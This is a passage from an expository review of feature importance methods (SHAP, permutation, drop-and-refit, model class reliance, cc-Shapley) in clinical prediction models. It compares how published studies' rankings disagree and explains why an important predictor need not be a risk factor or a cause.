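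Until recently, ordinary permutation was the easy choice with the available software. The *xplainfi* paper compares its own package with eight others. Most of the R packages offer ordinary permutation, but only *xplainfi* among them has a conditional version that works for any model. The Python package fippy has one too. *xplainfi* can generate new values by assuming a normal distribution, which is fast but limited to numeric predictors, or by using a modified random forest, which also handles categories but takes longer.

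*xplainfi* also provides confidence intervals and significance tests, which most of the other packages lack. It includes standard corrections for multiple testing, because checking many predictors produces false positives. If 40 laboratory tests were all useless, testing each at the 5% level would still flag two on average.

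## How far the measures agree in clinical data

Different importance measures usually rank predictors differently, even in the same patients. Some of the differences follow from how the measures are defined, but the definitions alone don't show how large they are in practice. A few clinical studies have compared rankings directly, but many of them changed the model and the measure at the same time.

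### Two ways to compare rankings

Spearman's rank correlation is the ordinary correlation calculated on ranks instead of scores. It is 1 if two rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and 0 on average if they are unrelated. Without ties, it equals

1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (m × (m² − 1))

where m is the number of predictors. The table shows a small example.

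| Predictor | Rank by measure 1 | Rank by measure 2 | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Lactate | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| FEV1 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Sodium | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Sex | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The squared rank differences add up to 8, so the correlation is 1 − 48/120 = 0.6. Swapping the last two predictors changes the correlation as much as swapping the first two, although most readers look only at the top of a chart.

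Top-k overlap is the share of the first k predictors that two rankings have in common, in any order. In the example, it is 100% for the top two and 67% for the top three.

Both statistics need a comparison with chance. Two random lists of lengths a and b, drawn from the same m predictors, share ab/m predictors on average. Two random top fives therefore share an average of 0.5 predictors if there are 50 in total, but 3.6 if there are seven. An overlap of 70% would be well above chance with 50 predictors but no better than chance with seven. For unrelated rankings, the standard deviation of Spearman's correlation is 1/√(m − 1), or 0.14 with 50 predictors and 0.30 with 12. With 12 predictors, values between about −0.6 and 0.6 are compatible with chance.

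Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) drew wide attention to conflicts between explanation methods in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They interviewed 25 data scientists at technology and finance companies, 21 of whom had often met conflicting explanations of the same prediction. All but one thought that scores from different methods were not directly comparable, so the researchers proposed comparing the top features, their order and their signs instead. Their statistics include top-k overlap and a stricter version that counts only features in the same position in both methods' lists.

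They then compared six explanation methods on several datasets, including records of criminal defendants and loan applicants. All six methods explain single predictions, and permutation importance was not among them, so the results don't transfer directly to a clinical importance chart. The methods disagreed more on the loan data, which had 20 features, than on the defendant data, which had seven. Some of that difference is expected by chance, because a feature has a 14% chance of holding the same position in two random rankings of seven features but only a 5% chance in two rankings of 20. Disagreement for a neural network was similar to or greater than that for logistic regression.

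### Separating the measure from the model

Two feature rankings can differ because they use different importance measures or because they come from models that have learned different things. Comparing a logistic regression's coefficients with a random forest's impurity importance mixes these two causes. Separating them requires varying either the measure or the model while keeping the other fixed.

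Fernández Alba, Carral San Laureano and colleagues (2026) provide figures for comparing the measures in *Logistic regression withstands comparison with machine learning for thyroid nodule malignancy risk*. They studied 861 patients who had thyroid surgery at a Spanish hospital, trained their models on the 432 treated before 2019, and tested them on the other 429. The models used 12 predictors, such as age, thyroid hormone tests and the nodule's appearance on ultrasound, to predict whether the thyroid contained cancer. Logistic regression, a random forest and XGBoost had almost the same AUC on the later patients (0.838, 0.843 and 0.844).

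| Rankings compared | What changes | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Standardised coefficients and SHAP, both for logistic regression | measure | 0.85 |
| SHAP for logistic regression and for XGBoost | model | 0.88 |
| SHAP for logistic regression and for the forest | model | 0.69 |
| Logistic coefficients and SHAP for XGBoost | both | 0.77 |
| Logistic coefficients and SHAP for the forest | both | 0.71 |

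Switching from coefficients to SHAP changed the ranking about as much as switching from logistic regression to XGBoost. A researcher who compared only the logistic regression coefficients with SHAP for XGBoost could easily have attributed the whole difference to the models.

The finer differences in the table are less reliable. The models represented the 12 predictors with 14 terms, and moving one term nine places, which shifts nine others by one, lowers a perfect rank correlation to 0.80. The coefficients and the forest's SHAP values also gave the same top six in the same order, which is hard to reconcile with a correlation of 0.71. If those were the top six of all 14 terms, the other eight would have to tend to run in opposite orders, with a correlation of about −0.57. The squared term for age may explain the discrepancy, since the published list shows age only once. A tree can make the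 same splits with age as with age squared, so the forest's SHAP values may have divided age's importance between the two terms.

Fernández Alba and colleagues suggest that the rankings were similar because the data contained few patterns that only a more complex model could capture. Adding nonlinear terms and interactions to the logistic regression did not improve it, which supports this explanation. The study did not calculate permutation importance.

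Levy, Lima and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Approaches for Hospital Acquired Pressure Injuries*, found a similar pattern in 57,227 hospital stays, 241 of which led to a pressure injury. For logistic regression, the average absolute SHAP values had a correlation of 0.914 with the standardised coefficients. This correlation is between the scores themselves, so it isn't directly comparable with the thyroid figures. SHAP rankings for logistic regression, a random forest and XGBoost were also strongly correlated, although poor nutrition, activity and moisture ranked high only for logistic regression, and smoking ranked high only for the two tree models.

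Levy and colleagues worry that such differences could confuse clinicians about which risk factors to focus on. They prefer logistic regression because it predicted at least as well (an AUC of 0.91, against 0.89 for the tree models) and its top predictors fit earlier research better. The first reason is sound, but the second is weaker. Nutrition, activity and moisture are parts of the Braden scale, which nurses use to assess the risk of pressure injuries, and so are mobility and friction, which all three models ranked high. The tree models may have obtained much of the same information from mobility and friction, in which case their low scores for nutrition and activity do not mean that they left out frailty.

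### Several measures on one model

Measures can disagree even when the model is correct and the predictors are unrelated. Suppose a logistic regression has a constant of −2.2 and three independent yes-or-no predictors. The table gives SHAP values on the log-odds scale and permutation importance measured as the rise in log loss.

| Predictor | Patients with it | Coefficient | Average absolute SHAP | Permutation importance |
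|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare diagnosis | 1% | 1.2 | 0.024 | 0.0024 |
| Current drug | 10% | 0.8 | 0.144 | 0.0082 |
| Male sex | 50% | 0.4 | 0.200 | 0.0046 |

Each measure puts a different predictor first. If a share q of patients have a predictor with coefficient b, its SHAP value is b × (1 − q) for those patients and −b × q for everyone else. The average absolute value is therefore

2 × q(1 − q) × |b|

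Permutation importance is roughly proportional to q(1 − q) × b², where q is the proportion of patients with the predictor and b is its coefficient. It gives extra weight to large effects because it squares the coefficient. SHAP gives a lot of weight to common predictors, while the raw coefficient does not account for how common a predictor is. The standardised coefficients are 0.12, 0.24 and 0.20, which rank the predictors in the same order as permutation importance.

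*Explaining patient-level prediction models using permutation feature importance and SHAP* (Markus, Fridgeirsson and colleagues, 2022) compared these three measures on the records of 289,082 Dutch patients aged 60 or over who had visited a general practitioner. Of these patients, 1.9% died within 90 days. A lasso regression selected 50 predictors, and the model retrained on those alone had an AUC of 0.78.

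| Rank | Coefficients | Permutation importance | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Corneal ulcer | Corneal ulcer | Vascular disorder of the pelvis |
| 2 | Vascular disorder of the pelvis | Vascular disorder of the pelvis | Corneal ulcer |
| 3 | Affective psychosis | Skin antibiotics | Affective psychosis |
| 4 | Hypertensive disorder | Temozolomide | Goserelin |
| 5 | Tumour in the chest | Tumour in the chest | Calcium channel blockers |

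The three top-five lists contain nine different predictors, and only two appear in all three. The coefficient list shares three predictors with each of the other lists, and the permutation importance and SHAP lists share two. This overlap is more than chance would produce, since two random top fives from 50 predictors share three or more only 0.5% of the time. But a reader who saw only one chart would miss at least two of the top five in either of the others.

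Goserelin, a hormone treatment used mainly for prostate cancer, ranked 45th by coefficient, 27th by permutation importance and 4th by SHAP. Under the formula for yes-or-no predictors, a predictor with one of the smallest coefficients can rank fourth by SHAP only if it is much more common than most of the others, and few of these patients can have been taking goserelin. Its high SHAP ranking seems more likely to come from an error in the estimates. Markus and colleagues used a sampling approximation on 1,000 patients, few of whom would have had any given uncommon record. They also describe averaging the Shapley values and ranking the results by absolute value. If they averaged the signed values, positive and negative contributions would have largely cancelled, leaving mostly noise.

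The permutation ranking has a problem too, because the researchers based it on accuracy, which hardly changes when so few patients die. Part of the disagreement may therefore come from how they calculated each measure, and repeating the study with log loss and more patients in the SHAP sample could give closer rankings.

The group continued this work in 2023 with *Challenges of Estimating Global Feature Importance in Real-World Health Care Data*, in which they used health records to examine computing time, the choice between methods and the interpretation of the results. They called for guidance on what to do when methods disagree. In *Understanding the Size of the Feature Importance Disagreement Problem in Real-World Data*, Markus, Fridgeirsson and colleagues (2023) altered four real datasets, two from the same Dutch database and two public, to measure how different kinds of complexity affect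 disagreement. Altering datasets is a better way to find the causes of disagreement than comparing published studies, which differ in their patients, outcomes, models and software all at once.

*Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction* (Kishore and Navaneethan, 2026) reports a more extreme disagreement, in a model that used 12 predictors to identify people with diabetes. High blood pressure ranked first by SHAP and last by permutation importance, while eating vegetables ranked tenth by SHAP and second by permutation importance. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of −0.46. With only 12 predictors, a correlation of this size could be due to chance (p = 0.14), so it does not show that the two measures tend to give opposite rankings.

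Kishore and Navaneethan attribute the low permutation rank of high blood pressure to related predictors, such as high cholesterol, which can replace some of the information lost by shuffling. They also attribute the high rank of vegetable consumption to related habits, claiming that shuffling it disrupts a cluster of healthy behaviours. The second explanation cannot be right, because shuffling one column leaves exercise, fruit and smoking unchanged. Correlation between predictors also cannot by itself explain why one predictor ranks low and the other high.

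Simpler explanations are possible. The final model combines a random forest with two boosted-tree models, but the published algorithm takes its SHAP values from the forest alone. The final model also gives the forest a negative weight, so the SHAP ranking may describe a component that the model partly subtracts.

The dataset also merges 100,000 clinical records with 253,680 responses to a telephone survey that included no blood tests. The researchers filled in the missing blood tests with the median, so 72% of people have the same value of HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar that doctors use to diagnose diabetes. Shuffling HbA1c leaves at least half of people with the value they already had (0.72² = 0.52), and its permutation importance was near zero. Kishore and Navaneethan recognise that this low score reflects the missing data. A model trained only on people with real blood tests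 had an AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.85 for the model trained on the merged data.

### Different models, different rankings

*Comparison of feature importance measures as explanations for classification models* (Saarela and Jauhiainen, 2021) compared the absolute coefficients of a lasso logistic regression with the impurity importance of a random forest. It did not test permutation importance. Because each measure came from a different model, differences in importance could come from either the model or the measure. The first dataset contains 30 measurements of cell nuclei from 569 breast tumours. The earlier scikit-learn example, in which an accurate forest appeared to have no important predictor, used the same data. Both models in the 2021 comparison had an AUC of 0.99 on this dataset.

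One of the three measurements of nuclear perimeter ranked first in the forest but 14th by absolute coefficient in the regression. One measurement of nuclear area tied for seventh in the forest and ranked last in the regression. Across all 30 measurements, the Spearman correlation between the two rankings, calculated from the published scores, is about 0.40.

Much of this disagreement concerns which near-duplicate gets the credit. The table shows three measurements of nuclear size from the same set.

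| Measurement | Absolute coefficient | Impurity importance |
|---|---|---|
| Radius | 3.17 | 0.113 |
| Perimeter | 0.48 | 0.145 |
| Area | 0.75 | 0.120 |

The lasso gave most of the weight to radius, while the forest divided its importance almost evenly, as expected from the earlier examples with FEV1 and FVC. Both models relied heavily on the size of the nuclei, so a pathologist would learn much the same thing from either chart, even though the correlation of 0.40 makes the conflict look serious.

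The second, harder dataset had 85 measurements of strength, flexibility and running style from 207 runners, 117 of whom had a knee injury. The AUC was 0.70 for the regression and 0.74 for the forest. Saarela and Jauhiainen repeated the analysis 100 times, with both the real outcomes and shuffled ones, and selected the features whose importance was significantly higher with the real outcomes. They selected 61 features for the regression and 22 for the forest, with 13 on both lists.

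The two lists, with 61 and 22 of the 85 features, have 13 in common. Random lists of these lengths would share about 16 on average (61 × 22/85), and would share 13 or fewer about 11% of the time, so the overlap is no evidence of agreement. The lists are a poor basis for comparison, however, because a list with 61 of 85 features hardly separates the important from the unimportant.

The scores themselves agree better for the highest-ranked features. The forest's top two features were age and left hip strength, which ranked third and first by absolute coefficient. Right hip strength ranked third in the forest but had a coefficient of only 0.10, compared with 0.89 for the left. A runner's two hips probably have similar strength, so the lasso may again have chosen one of two related measurements.

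*Elucidating Discrepancy in Explanations of Predictive Models Developed using EMR* (Brankovic, Huang and colleagues, 2023) also changed the model and the measure together. It compared lasso coefficients, SHAP for XGBoost, and a method that traces a neural network's output back to its inputs. The models predicted children's readmission to hospital within 30 days in one dataset and deterioration in adults within eight hours in the other. Agreement was generally poor to moderate, and the top-five lists from any two methods shared between one and three predictors.

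Counting only exact matches understates the agreement in these results. In the adult data, systolic blood pressure was in one top five and the number of systolic readings was in another, which counts as a complete mismatch. In the readmission data, all three methods ranked the number of previous hospital stays first, but the square of that number took another of the regression's top five places.

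*Scalable Clinical Data Infrastructure and Comparative ML Evaluation for Hospitalisation Risk Prediction* (Aslam, Chapman and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner comparison because it applies the same measures to two models, a lasso regression and a random forest. Both used UK general-practice records to predict emergency hospital admission within a year among people aged 65 or over. They were trained on 570,125 patients and tested on 63,347, with 1,011 predictors covering diagnoses, prescriptions and demographics. On the test set, the lasso had an AUC of 0.733 and the random forest 0.710.

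Being housebound and taking an oral anticoagulant, which prevents blood clots, ranked first and second by permutation importance in both the forest and the lasso. With about a thousand predictors, this agreement is very unlikely to be due to chance. The forest's top ten also included dementia, atrial fibrillation and iron-deficiency anaemia, while the lasso's included no diagnoses.

Aslam and colleagues suggest that the forest captured risks from specific diagnoses that the lasso's linear form made less visible. Overlap between diagnoses and prescriptions is at least as plausible an explanation. Atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, is a common reason for prescribing anticoagulants, and iron deficiency is a reason for prescribing iron. The lasso may have assigned most of the importance to the prescription, while the forest divided it between the prescription and the diagnosis.

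Changing the measure had a more visible effect than changing the model. In both models, age ranked first by a wide margin under SHAP but outside the top two under permutation importance. This may be partly because age varies among all patients, whereas most other predictors are yes-or-no records that apply to a minority. For example, if age is roughly normally distributed and has a coefficient of 0.3 per standard deviation, its average absolute SHAP value is 0.24. The average for a yes-or-no predictor that applies to 5% of patients and has a coefficient of 1.4 is only 0.13. The two are almost level under permutation importance, because the squared coefficient times the variance is 0.090 for age and 0.093 for the other predictor. The researchers also measured permutation importance by squared error, which tends to favour predictors that identify a small group at high risk.

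### Does agreement show that a ranking is right?

Saarela and Jauhiainen recommend combining several techniques. They cite an argument by Albert Gifi (the pseudonym of a group of Leiden University statisticians) that a conclusion is more likely to reflect something real in the data if different techniques lead to it. Brankovic and colleagues go further, saying that sufficiently different methods would have to agree before clinicians could trust them to guide treatment.

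Agreement between two measures is stronger evidence that a predictor is useful when the measures make mistakes for different reasons. Suppose 20 of 100 predictors are useful, and a measure flags 80% of the useful ones and 10% of the useless ones. It then flags 16 useful and 8 useless predictors, so 67% of its flags are correct. If a second measure is equally good and its mistakes are unrelated to the first's, both will flag an average of 12.8 useful and 0.8 useless predictors, so about 94% of the predictors flagged by both will be useful. If the second measure makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, the figure stays at 67%.

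Measures calculated from the same patients usually share some of their mistakes. If chance made a blood test look useful in one hospital's data, a logistic regression and a forest could both learn the pattern, and the test would then score as important on every measure. Testing on held-out patients reduces this problem, but not errors that affect the whole database. In the tamoxifen study, the label "White" was among the top two features in three models, probably because it partly indicated where a patient had been treated. The same result from a fourth or fifth model would not have made the finding more credible.

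Impurity importance in a forest and gain in XGBoost are both biased towards predictors with many possible cut points. If both rank a continuous blood test as important, their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between either one and a likelihood-ratio test.

Disagreement between two rankings doesn't prove that either is wrong. In the earlier formula for walking distance, FVC had an importance of 2 by ordinary permutation and 0.19 by drop-and-refit. Both numbers are correct, because the first measures how much the model relies on FVC and the second measures how much FVC adds to the other predictors. Averaging the two ranks would measure neither, and a clinic that insisted on agreement would discard a correct answer.

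Researchers seem to have few good ways to choose between conflicting explanations. Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners pairs of explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or were unsure what to do. Deciding in advance what the ranking is for makes the choice much easier, because the purpose often determines which measure to use.

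A second measure is still useful as a check on the first, and this use is easier to defend than treating their agreement as proof. A large gap between them is a reason to look for near-duplicate predictors, filled-in values or an unsuitable performance score. In the Dutch mortality study, the three ranks of goserelin would justify recalculating the SHAP values with more patients before publishing any of the charts.

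### When to expect agreement

In one simple case, nearly all the measures must agree. Suppose the outcome is numeric, the model is linear and correct, and the predictors are uncorrelated and normally distributed. If b is a predictor's standardised coefficient, its scores are:

| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Standardised coefficient | size of b |
| Average absolute SHAP | 0.8 × size of b |
| Permutation importance, ordinary or conditional | 2 × b² |
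| Drop-and-refit importance | b² |
| SAGE | b² |

All of these scores increase with the size of b, so they rank the predictors identically. Real data differ from this case in several ways, each of which can cause the measures to produce different rankings.

Correlation between predictors is probably the most important cause of disagreement. It allows models with similar performance to assign importance differently, and it makes measures of how much a model relies on a predictor differ from measures of what that predictor adds to the others. In the tumour data, rankings can change substantially because several columns describe almost the same thing. The measures should therefore agree more on groups of related predictors than on individual columns.

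The measures also disagree when the data mix common and rare predictors, even if the predictors are uncorrelated, as the example with three yes-or-no predictors shows. In such data, standardised coefficients and permutation importance should agree fairly well if the model is a simple logistic regression and the score is log loss. SHAP is likely to rank common predictors higher than either of those measures does.

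Curved relationships and interactions matter more when comparing models. If risk rises at both low and high body temperatures, a forest can learn the pattern, but a logistic regression with one linear term for temperature may give it a coefficient near zero. The rankings then differ because the models have learned different patterns, and the better model's ranking deserves more weight. The thyroid data had little structure of this kind, and the rankings agreed fairly well. Similar AUCs do not guarantee such agreement, since both breast tumour models had an AUC of 0.99 but their rankings differed widely.

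Small samples also produce disagreement. Suppose two predictors have true importances that differ by 0.010, and each estimate has an independent standard error of 0.005. The estimates will be in the wrong order about 8% of the time. If the true difference is only 0.002, this rises to about 39%. Predictors in the middle and lower parts of a ranking often have nearly equal scores, so their order can change even when the method stays the same. This is one reason a few strong predictors may stay at the top of every ranking while the rest change order.

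A comparison of measures should therefore also test how well each measure agrees with itself across samples of patients. An analyst can calculate permutation importance on two bootstrap samples of the held-out patients and correlate the two rankings. If that correlation is only 0.7, then a correlation of 0.7 between permutation importance and SHAP is no evidence that the measures differ. Retraining the model on several bootstrap samples would also include the uncertainty from training. Levy and colleagues did something similar when they resampled patients to obtain confidence intervals for the agreement between models, but most published comparisons report only a single correlation or pair of lists.

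## From an important predictor to a risk factor or a cause

A ranking can be stable, and several measures can agree on it, but it still describes a model. Papers often go further and call the top predictors "risk factors", or propose treating them. That conclusion depends on four claims:

1. This model ranks the predictor high.
2. Other models that predict equally well would also rank it high.
3. The predictor is associated with the outcome in patients generally.
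4. Changing the predictor would change the outcome.

Each claim needs its own evidence, because any of them can be true while the next is false. The term "risk factor" is ambiguous, since some researchers use it for anything associated with the outcome and others use it only for causes.

### Do equally good models rank the same predictors high?

In *Why predicting risk can't identify 'risk factors'* (2022), Markus, Rijnbeek and Reps tested how much a model's predictors depend on choices researchers make before fitting it. They predicted nine events within a year, including heart attack, stroke, appendicitis and Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. The US Food and Drug Administration had listed all nine as outcomes of interest after COVID-19 vaccination.

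The data came from seven databases of insurance claims or health records, five American, one German and one Japanese. For each event, the researchers also varied which diagnosis codes counted as a case and which people entered the study. Some combinations had too few cases or lacked the necessary data. The rest gave 457 lasso logistic regressions, about 50 per event. The candidate predictors were age group, sex, and every condition and drug recorded in the previous year. Lasso selected between 2 and 1,436 of these per model.

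To compare the selections, they used a stability score that is 1 if all models select the same predictors and about 0 if they overlap only by chance:

stability = 1 − (average selection variance) / (s × (1 − s))

Here s is the average share of candidates that a model selects. If a share p of F models select a predictor, its selection variance is p(1 − p) × F/(F − 1). Suppose three models each select two of six candidates. All three select age, two also select lactate and one also selects sodium. Lactate and sodium each have a variance of 1/3 and the other four have a variance of 0, so the average is 0.11. With s = 1/3, the stability is 1 − 0.11/0.22 = 0.5.

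None of the nine events reached that level. The highest stability was 0.18 for the full models and 0.44 for the top predictors ranked by absolute coefficient. Events with more cases had more stable models (correlation 0.89).

The choice of database had the largest effect on which predictors ranked in the top ten. Models from different databases shared few of their top ten predictors for any event. For heart attack and for strokes caused by blocked arteries, models from the same database had similar top tens even when the researchers changed the definition of a case or of the study population. For Guillain-Barré syndrome, which had few cases, the top tens hardly overlapped even within a database.

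The signs of the coefficients varied too. Among predictors that appeared in at least three models for an event, between 27% and 54% always had the same sign. These percentages somewhat understate how consistent the signs were, because a predictor with one exception among dozens of models counts as inconsistent. If each model independently had a 90% chance of giving a predictor a positive coefficient, the predictor would keep the same sign across three models 73% of the time, but across 30 models only 4% of the time.

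Some reversals probably arise from differences between the databases and overlap among the predictors. Being aged 65 to 69 raised the predicted risk of heart attack in some models and lowered it in others. One database covers mostly people over 65, so a 67-year-old is among the youngest in it, and another covers people up to 65. Many of the predictors also overlap. Those selected most often for heart attack include "heart disease", "ischemic heart disease" and "myocardial disease", and a lasso can easily select one in place of another.

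Despite this, the models' AUC was only slightly lower on average in new databases than in their own, though it varied more. A good AUC at a second hospital therefore doesn't confirm the importance chart.

Markus and colleagues did not refit the lasso on resampled patients from one database, so their results cannot be used to separate chance selection from real differences between populations. They also tested no other type of model. To find risk factors, they recommend checking whether a result holds across settings, or testing each predictor on its own. Testing predictors one at a time stops near-duplicates from displacing each other, and it is a suitable way to check whether a predictor is associated with the outcome. But it does not adjust for other variables, such as age, so grey hair would count as a risk factor for stroke.

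### Model class reliance

Equally accurate models can rely on different predictors because replacing a predictor with a near-duplicate reduces accuracy only slightly. In the earlier walking-distance example, all variables are standardised, FEV1 and FVC correlate at 0.9, and the best linear model is 0.50 × FEV1, with a mean squared error of 0.75. Moving a weight of w from FEV1 to FVC adds 0.2 × w² to that error. Moving a weight of 0.2 therefore increases the error by 0.008, or about 1%.

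Fisher, Rudin and Dominici define a model's reliance on a predictor as the ratio of the model's loss after switching that predictor's values among patients to its loss before. They extend this measure from a single model to a class of models, such as all linear models. The analyst chooses the class and how much worse than a reference model its members may perform. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest reliance among the models within that limit.

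The table works this out for all linear models of FEV1 and FVC, with the best one as the reference.

| Extra loss allowed | Reliance on FEV1 | Reliance on FVC |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1.67 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 1.26 to 2.23 | 1.00 to 1.09 |
| 5% | 1.02 to 3.11 | 0.98 to 1.43 |

With a tolerance of 1%, every acceptable model relies more on FEV1 than on FVC, so their order reflects the data rather than one team's choice of model. With a tolerance of 5%, the order depends on the model. For example, the model 0.07 × FEV1 + 0.43 × FVC is acceptable, although it hardly uses FEV1. It explains 21% of the variation in walking distance, compared with 25% for the best model.

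The tolerance is a judgement, but the number of patients gives some guidance. With 400 held-out patients, a 1% difference in loss between two of these models is about one standard error, which is too small to show reliably which model is better. Reporting a single ranking from such data amounts to picking one model from a large set.

The range is much harder to compute for forests and neural networks than for linear models. Retraining models repeatedly shows only part of it. Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, trained logistic regressions and neural networks 100 times each, on simulated data and on records of death within 30 days of a heart attack. In the simulation with 5,000 training patients, average accuracy was 74.0% or 74.1% for every type of model, but the risk estimates for the same patient varied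 far more between runs for the networks than for logistic regression. Changing only the random numbers used in training could produce about as much variation as drawing a new training sample.

Miller and Blume measured predictions rather than feature importance, but two networks that give the same patient different risks must use the patient's data differently, so their importance charts may also differ.

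### Averaging the models or averaging their scores

If several models are equally good, an analyst can compute importance for each model and average the scores, or average the models' predictions and compute importance once for the combined model. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues, 2026) found that the second method is more accurate for some measures.

This is because errors can cancel when predictions are averaged, but not when losses are. Suppose a patient's true risk is 30%, and two models predict 20% and 40%. Each model's expected Brier score is 0.01 worse than if it had predicted 30%. Averaging the scores keeps that difference, while averaging the predictions gives 30% and removes it.

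Drop-and-refit importance subtracts the losses of two separately trained models, so such errors affect it directly. For squared error, and assuming that the errors common to all the models cancel out in the subtraction, the paper shows that averaging predictions multiplies the error in the importance score by

r + (1 − r)/B

where B is the number of models and r is the correlation between their predictions. With ten models and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 0.55. The error from having a limited number of test patients comes on top of this. SAGE benefits for a similar reason.

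The gain should be small for both ordinary and conditional permutation importance, because the same model makes the predictions before and after shuffling and most of its error cancels. For ordinary permutation, this argument holds only if every combination of predictor values can occur in real patients, and some combinations of FEV1 and FVC cannot.

In simulations with 20 predictors and 512 observations, drop-and-refit scores from the combined neural network were closer to the truth and better separated useful predictors from useless ones. Paillard and colleagues then predicted body mass index (BMI) from blood proteins in 46,382 participants of the UK Biobank health study. Of 2,922 proteins, they kept the 50 most strongly associated with BMI and trained ten boosted-tree models on resampled participants. The combined model had an R² of 0.62, compared with an average of 0.54 for the single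 models.

Both approaches gave high drop-and-refit scores to leptin, a hormone that fat cells release, and to FABP4, a protein closely linked to body fat. Their scores differed for IGFBP-1 and IGFBP-2, two proteins that bind insulin-like growth factors. The combined model gave both a clear score, but when the researchers averaged the single models' scores, the error bars largely overlapped zero. Earlier research connects both proteins with insulin and fat mass, so the combined model's result is plausible, but nobody knows their true importance.

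The ten models also had very different settings, with maximum tree depths from 5 to 30 and learning rates from 0.01 to 1. Some were probably poor, and combining poor models can improve results more than combining well-tuned ones.

Either form of averaging can hide the disagreement between models that model class reliance is meant to measure. If five models rely on FEV1 and five on FVC, the chart for the combined model shows two bars of middling height, and a reader would not learn that either measurement is enough on its own.

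### Important but unrelated to the outcome

Even if every good model relies on a predictor, the predictor may have no association with the outcome. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give an example with two predictors. A doctor measures patients' blood glucose to find out who has diabetes, but the patients have eaten breakfast. Glucose follows the formula

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrate + 40 × diabetes + noise

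where carbohydrate is the amount eaten at breakfast and diabetes is 1 or 0. In the example, 15% of patients have diabetes, breakfasts average 60 grams of carbohydrate with a standard deviation of 25, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. What patients ate has nothing to do with whether they have diabetes.

These assumptions imply an exact logistic regression:

log-odds of diabetes = −43.7 + 0.4 × glucose − 0.16 × carbohydrate

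In the model, every extra 10 grams of carbohydrate multiplies the odds of diabetes by 0.20. A reader of the coefficient table could wrongly conclude that a large breakfast protects against diabetes. The risks for three patients with the same glucose show why the model gives this result.

| Glucose | Carbohydrate at breakfast | Risk of diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 30 g | 97% |
| 130 | 60 g | 21% |
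| 130 | 90 g | 0.2% |

A large breakfast explains the high glucose, which leaves less reason to suspect diabetes. Glucose is a collider, a common effect of two causes. Two unrelated causes become associated when an analysis holds their common effect fixed, which is called collider bias. Carbohydrate is also called a suppressor because it helps the model by removing irrelevant variation from another predictor.

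Carbohydrate alone has an AUC of 0.5, but adding it to glucose raises the AUC from 0.977 to 0.998, so the model should use it. Permutation importance and drop-and-refit would both give carbohydrate a positive score, and these scores would correctly measure the model's reliance on it and the value it adds, respectively. Neither score would be evidence that people who eat large breakfasts have a different risk of diabetes. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) summarises tests in which several popular methods gave importance to suppressors that had no association with the outcome. For Shapley values, the result can depend on which version the analyst uses.

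Martin and Haufe propose causal-context Shapley values (cc-Shapley), which avoid the problem. Ordinary Shapley values score carbohydrate by comparing patients with the same observed glucose. The cc-Shapley score is instead based on what would happen if someone had set glucose to that value. A glucose level set this way would carry no information about breakfast or diabetes, so carbohydrate gets a score of zero. Glucose's score still includes how much more informative it becomes once the breakfast is known.

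In a second simulated example, high BMI was associated with a higher risk of diabetes, but ordinary Shapley values made it look protective. The predictors included fasting glucose and long-term blood sugar, which both depend on BMI and on diabetes. The cc-Shapley values showed high BMI raising the risk.

This correction requires the analyst to know which variables cause which, and to assume that no unmeasured variable affects several of them. The calculation also requires two fitted models for each predictor paired with each subset of the others, which is impractical with 40 blood tests. A score of zero would also mislead a clinic deciding whether to ask patients about breakfast, because the answer improves the diagnosis.

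Collider bias can also come from the way patients enter a database. Suppose pneumonia and heart failure each affect 10% of a population, independently, and a hospital admits exactly those people who have at least one of them. Among the admitted patients with pneumonia, 10% have heart failure. Among those without pneumonia, all of them do, because they would not otherwise have been admitted. In any good model trained on the hospital's records, pneumonia would be a very strong predictor of heart failure, even though the two are unrelated in the population. Real admission rules are less strict, so the bias is usually smaller.

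### Would changing the predictor change the outcome?

Even when an association holds in the whole population, the outcome can still be causing the predictor, in which case treating the predictor may not change the outcome. Leptin predicts BMI well because fat cells make it, so a high level is largely a consequence of body fat.

A subtler mistake is to read every coefficient in a regression table as the whole effect of its variable. Daniel Westreich and Sander Greenland named this the "Table 2 fallacy" in 2013, after the table in which many epidemiology papers list their adjusted estimates. In their example, researchers estimate the effect of HIV infection on stroke, adjusting for age and smoking. If those are the only common causes of HIV and stroke, the HIV coefficient measures the whole effect of HIV. But the smoking coefficient leaves out any effect that smoking has through HIV, because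 the model holds HIV status fixed.

The lung-function example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose smoking lowers FEV1 by half a standard deviation, and the log-odds of death are

−2 − 0.8 × FEV1 + 0.3 × smoking

The smoking coefficient is 0.3, an odds ratio of 1.35. But smoking also raises the log-odds by 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 through its effect on FEV1, so its total effect is about 0.7, an odds ratio of 2.0. The table would make smoking look much less harmful than it is, although every coefficient is correct. If poverty leads to both smoking and early death, the smoking coefficient is wrong even as a measure of the effect that does not pass through FEV1.

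Reading an importance chart causally extends this mistake to every predictor in the model. The chart puts causes, their consequences and markers of both on one scale, and a cause's score falls when the model also includes the steps through which it acts. Researchers who want to estimate an effect usually choose one exposure, state what intervention would change it, and then decide which variables to adjust for, but none of this is needed to build a good prediction model.

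Treatment can even reverse the sign of an association. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described a 1990s project to predict death from pneumonia so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network predicted best, with an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But simple rules learned from the same data predicted that patients with asthma were less likely to die.

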